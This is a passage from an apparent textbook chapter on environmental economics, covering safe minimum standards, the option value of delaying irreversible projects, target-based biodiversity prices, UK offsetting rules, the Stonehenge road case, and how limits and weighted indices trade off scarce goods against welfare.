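In the second game, the worst outcome is paying to preserve the plant and suffering the epidemic anyway, so the worst-case rule favors letting the plant go extinct. Yet preservation has the same expected benefit in both games. If the uncertain event has a 50% chance, preservation lowers the expected loss by 40 units, from 50 to 10 in the first game and from 100 to 60 in the second. Ready and Bishop concluded that the standard is intuitively appealing but game theory cannot justify it.

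### Things that nothing else can replace

Another argument for limits comes from strong sustainability. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the view that natural systems contribute things that manufactured goods cannot replace. Weak sustainability, by contrast, allows a country to run down its forests if it builds enough factories and schools. Environmental economists call the parts of nature that have no adequate replacement, such as a stable climate, "critical natural capital".

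But if nothing can replace these things, an accurate sum of welfare would already protect them, so a planner who knew which things were irreplaceable would need no separate limit.

But planners don't know this, because they can learn little about large losses from small ones. A planner who wrongly assumes that nature is replaceable may destroy something that no later generation can do without. The opposite mistake means giving up some consumption, which is usually easier to recover from. This is a good reason to limit damage to soil, fresh water and the climate. It is a weaker reason to protect a single beetle species or the charitable fund's tapes, because most people's lives would be much the same without them. A limit for those has to be justified by their final value, or by what we owe to the few people who would miss them.

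### What waiting is worth

A planner who sets no limit still has reason to be cautious about irreversible losses. Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the expected net benefits of a development whose damage cannot be undone.

Suppose a dam would produce 60 units of welfare per decade and permanently flood a valley. Left alone, the valley would produce 45 units this decade and either 10 or 100 the next, with equal probability, depending on what botanists find there. The average for the second decade is 55, so the dam looks better in both decades.

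| Plan | This decade | Next decade, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Never build | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Wait, then build whatever the botanists find | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Wait, then build only if the valley is worth 10 | 45 | 80 | 125 |

Waiting is the best plan because the council can build the dam if the valley turns out to be ordinary and keep the valley if it doesn't. The 80 in the last row is the average of 60 and 100. Being able to use the botanists' findings adds 20 units to the value of waiting, which a planner who compared only averages would miss.

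The 20 units depend on three conditions. The council has to learn something by waiting, what it learns has to be able to change its decision, and the dam has to be harder to undo than the delay. If the council could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, it should build now and would get 140 units on average.

The last condition matters for the fund. Its tapes are decaying, so waiting may be the irreversible choice. The fund could fit the hearing aids next year, although 2,000 people would go another year without them.

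The argument does not support an absolute limit either. If the dam produced 66 units per decade instead of 60, building now would be worth 132 units and waiting would be worth 128. The possibility of learning more has a finite value, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

HM Treasury recommends a version of this calculation, real options analysis, for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse. It also warns that the method usually requires probabilities for different scenarios and can make an appraisal look more precise than it is. That is a serious problem for the valley, where the reason to wait is that nobody knows much about it yet.

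### Setting a price from a target

A government can also derive a price from a limit. *Bringing the economics of biodiversity into policy and decision-making* (Groom, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for wildlife, as Britain already does for carbon emissions. The method has four steps.

1. The government adopts a binding target, such as a certain average chance of survival for threatened species.
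2. Analysts list ways to restore habitat, from the cheapest per unit of improvement to the most expensive.
3. They work down the list until the target is met. The cost of the last unit of improvement becomes the price.
4. Officials multiply each public project's effect on biodiversity by that price. University of Exeter's *A price to account for biodiversity in central government guidance* explains that the result goes into the project's accounts as a cost if biodiversity falls and a benefit if it rises.

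Nobody has to ask households what a bird is worth, so the price avoids the problems of willingness-to-pay surveys.

Groom and colleagues apply the method to European species. They assume that a species' chance of survival is (H/H₀)^z, where H is its remaining habitat, H₀ is its original habitat and z is about 0.25. Losing half the original habitat lowers the chance from 100% to 84%, and losing the rest lowers it to zero. The average chance of survival across species is now about 75%. They then price a project that would replace pristine forest with a plantation and lower this average by 0.0017 percentage points.

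| Target for average survival | Price per percentage point | Charge for the plantation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no further loss) | €70,000 | About €120 |
| 0.80 | €1.5 billion | €2.6 million |
| 0.85 | €8.8 billion | €15 million |
| 0.90 | €41 billion | €70 million |

The loss of forest is nearly the same in every row, but the charge ranges from the price of a pair of shoes to €70 million. The charge varies because it measures the cost of meeting the government's target, and a modest target costs little to meet. Ministers who find the charge inconvenient can therefore reduce it by lowering the target.

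The figures are also uncertain, with charges for a target of 0.90 ranging from €13 million to €615 million across plausible values of z. They are too low because the calculation counts the farm rent landowners would lose but sets the cost of restoration work at zero. Charging for damage also doesn't restore anything by itself. Groom and colleagues say the government must also commit to meeting the target, as it has for carbon.

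Another weakness of an average target is that one species' gain can offset another's loss. Suppose two species have survival chances of 90% and 60%. A project that changed these to 100% and 50% would leave the average at 75%, so it would incur no charge. Groom and colleagues therefore suggest separate targets, each with its own price, for things that cannot replace each other. If the second species had its own target of 60%, the project would have to pay for that species' ten-point loss, however much the first species gained.

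### What can replace what

Schemes for offsetting damage face the same problem. If a developer destroys a meadow, someone has to decide whether a new wood counts as a replacement. In 2024 England began requiring most developments to leave biodiversity at least 10% higher than before, with stricter trading rules for more distinctive habitats. The table compares these rules with the treatment of carbon and with what Groom and colleagues suggest for species.

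| What is lost | What can make up for it |
|---|---|
| A tonne of carbon dioxide | Any other tonne |
| A common habitat of low distinctiveness | Any habitat at least as distinctive |
| A habitat of medium distinctiveness | The same broad type, or something more distinctive |
| A habitat of high distinctiveness | The same habitat |
| An abundant species (proposal) | Possibly a different species that is at risk |
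| A species at risk (proposal) | The same species |
| An irreplaceable habitat, such as ancient woodland | Nothing |

The proposal for species lets a project offset harm to a common species by helping a rare one, but not the other way round. For example, a project could make up for harming sparrows by helping a rare warbler. This gives rare species extra protection without anyone having to say how many sparrows a warbler is worth.

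Stricter rules cost more because they leave fewer ways to replace a loss. Groom and colleagues point out that if a scheme allows only the same habitat in the same area, the price becomes the cost of replacing what was there. Ancient woodland has no replacement cost, because nobody can plant a 400-year-old wood. Government guidance quoted in IHBC's *Government UK on 'How to treat irreplaceable habitat for biodiversity net gain'* therefore lets developers destroy irreplaceable habitat only in exceptional circumstances. This limit isn't absolute, and developers who get permission must minimise the damage and agree on compensation case by case.

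### Losses that British officials cannot price

The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery (2026) argues that some aspects of nature, including the inherent value of biodiversity, "can never be meaningfully valued". Defra partly agrees in its official guidance. It says that where a loss of biodiversity is too difficult to value, appraisers can set a constraint that every option must meet, such as no net loss on an official measure. If some loss still occurs, they should count at least the cost of replacing or offsetting it.

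"No net loss" protects only a total, so a project can destroy one thing and make up for it with another, as far as the measure and the trading rules allow. Defra also tells appraisers to consider tipping points and the combined effect of many decisions, but this guidance doesn't set limits.

HM Treasury's guidance lets officials treat an environmental concern as an objective, a condition for success or a cost, and this choice can decide whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a road would bring net benefits of £30 million but destroy a beetle species' only colony. If keeping the colony is one of the project's objectives, officials must reject the road before comparing costs and benefits, because an option that fails its objectives cannot count as value for money. If losing the colony is a cost, the road goes ahead unless the colony is worth more than £30 million.

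When officials can't put a price on such a cost, they can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision, which here is £30 million. They can then use past evidence to judge whether the cost is likely to be that large. But for the last colony of its kind, there may be no comparable case.

Discounting can also make permanent losses look small. Under the rates that HM Treasury published in February 2026, £100 of damage in 100 years counted as about £5 today. For appraisals that look more than 50 years ahead, the Treasury also asks officials to repeat the calculation without the part of the discount rate that reflects impatience, which raises the figure to about £8. It asks for this because it objects on ethical grounds to applying impatience when a policy irreversibly transfers wealth from future people to present ones. But the second calculation is only a test, and officials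 can still choose the option that does worse on it.

### A road past Stonehenge

Heritage policy also combines limits with prices. Listing a building makes permission to demolish it much harder to get, but doesn't rule it out. The 2024 version of England's national planning policy said that substantial harm to the most important sites should be "wholly exceptional", but allowed it if it was necessary to achieve public benefits that outweighed it. For lesser harm, planners weighed the damage against the benefits. The culture department has been developing a framework for valuing heritage as a form of capital, and Defra's *Enabling a Natural Capital Approach guidance* (2025) recommends that framework for natural sites that are also cultural ones.

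Both approaches apply to Stonehenge, where a busy road runs close to the stones. The government planned to put about two miles of the road in a tunnel, and used a survey to estimate how much people would pay to no longer see or hear the traffic. That estimate accounted for most of the benefits that officials expressed in money. But the tunnel's western entrance needed a deep cutting inside the World Heritage Site, which would have permanently destroyed part of an ancient landscape.

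The planning inspectors recommended refusal, but the transport secretary approved the scheme in 2020, judging the harm to be less than substantial and outweighed by the benefits. The High Court overturned the approval in 2021, partly because the minister had not properly considered alternatives such as a longer tunnel. Ministers approved the scheme again in 2023, and a new government cancelled it in 2024 to save money.

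The case is awkward for both approaches. A quieter visit was much easier to value by survey than unexcavated archaeology. The limit depended on the word "substantial", and the inspectors and the minister disagreed about whether that word applied. The archaeology stayed in the ground mainly because the tunnel was expensive.

### How limits go wrong

The strictest kind of limit gives a scarce good absolute priority over welfare. Suppose the fund could reduce the chance of a fire destroying its restored tapes from two in a million to one in a million, for the price of 2,000 hearing aids. If the tapes had absolute priority, the fund would have to buy that reduction, then pay for the next tiny one, and it would never fit any hearing aids.

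A more practical limit allows some risk, say a 1% chance of losing the tapes in a century. But it would allow a project that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.9% and forbid one that raised it from 0.99% to 1.01%, however large the second project's benefits. If several projects each added 0.2 percentage points, the first five would reach the limit, and the sixth would be forbidden even though it added no more risk than the others.

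Limits also give no guidance above the minimum. If the rule is to keep at least 50 rhinos, a planner with 60 can let ten die for a trivial gain. The rule doesn't help if the population is already below 50, because every option then breaks it, or if there is only enough money to keep one of two species above its minimum.

The cost of meeting a limit can also fall unevenly. In the European example of Groom and colleagues, the cheapest places to reduce extinction risk are mostly in Spain, Portugal and around the Mediterranean. A Europe-wide target would therefore take a lot of land from southern farmers to protect species that people in the north may value just as much. The government could compensate the farmers, but the target doesn't require it.

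The welfare lost to a limit can also add up unnoticed. If the fund always saved the last recordings of a language, it would give up the hearing aids' expected 1,800 units of welfare for the tapes' 400, a loss of 1,400. The fund might accept that once, but with 50 such languages it would lose 70,000 units. Because restoration works only 80% of the time, it would still expect to lose ten of the languages' recordings.

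### Softer limits

A planner can soften a limit by penalizing each loss more heavily as the population nears the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 50 rhinos and the planner subtracts 1,000/(n − 50) from the score when n are alive. The penalty is 10 with 150 rhinos, 100 with 60, and 1,000 with 51. Losing one rhino raises the penalty by about 0.1 when 150 are alive and by about 11 when 60 are, so the planner has a reason to act long before the population reaches 50.

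However, this penalty becomes infinite at 50. If every option has some chance of taking the population to 50, they all have an expected score of minus infinity, and the planner can't rank them. A penalty used with probabilities therefore has to stay finite, so a large enough benefit can justify crossing the line.

Another approach is to change how scores are combined. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compare two countries scored from 0 to 1 on two indicators. One scores 0.5 on both, and the other scores 1 and 0. An ordinary average gives both countries 0.5, so a perfect score on one indicator makes up for a zero on the other. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, gives the first country 0.5 and the second 0.

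The table adds some less extreme cases. The last column uses an ordinary average unless one score falls below a limit of 0.2, in which case the total is capped at that score.

| Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest score | Average with a limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
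| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean penalises imbalance gradually, but it rules out trade-offs only when a score is zero. Scores of 1 and 0.01 have a geometric mean of 0.1, the same as scores of 0.1 and 0.1. Using the lowest score as the overall score rules out all trade-offs, so improving any indicator except the worst doesn't change the result. The method in the last column allows trade-offs only above the limit, but its score drops suddenly at 0.2.

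For the geometric mean to protect scarce things, a score of zero also has to mean that the thing is gone, or close to it. Many indices instead give 0 to the worst country in the group and 1 to the best. A country with plenty of forest would then score zero for forests if all the others had more, and the geometric mean would reduce its whole score to zero.

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on ten made-up countries and found that most produced similar rankings. The rankings differed mainly for countries with unbalanced scores and for methods that took their weights from the data. So the choice of formula may matter little until a good is close to running out.

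### Choosing between designs

A limit makes most sense when a loss would be permanent, when people know roughly where the danger begins, and when avoiding it is fairly cheap. It is also useful when estimates of the cost of protection are much more reliable than estimates of what would be lost. A weight is better when losses are gradual or reversible, or when one budget must cover many scarce goods.

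Planners can use both, with a limit to prevent the worst losses and a weight for everything above that limit. The table compares a limit with three weighting designs: a curve on which each extra unit is worth less than the one before, a sum that counts each feature once, and a penalty for destroying what already exists.

| Design | What it protects | What a planner needs to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
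| Flattening curve | The last units of a good | How quickly value levels off, and which things count as the same good | If the curve is too shallow, ordinary gains can outweigh the last unit |
| Sum over features | Features found nowhere else | The features, their weights and each item's chance of survival | It ignores how many of a kind are left, and can treat a copy as a full replacement |
| Charge for destruction | Particular things that already exist | What existed before, and how large the charge should be | It can overprotect minor things, or justify destroying one treasure to save two |
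| Limit | A minimum amount or chance of survival | Where the danger begins, and who will pay | It ignores losses above the minimum, and can demand any sacrifice to avoid crossing it |
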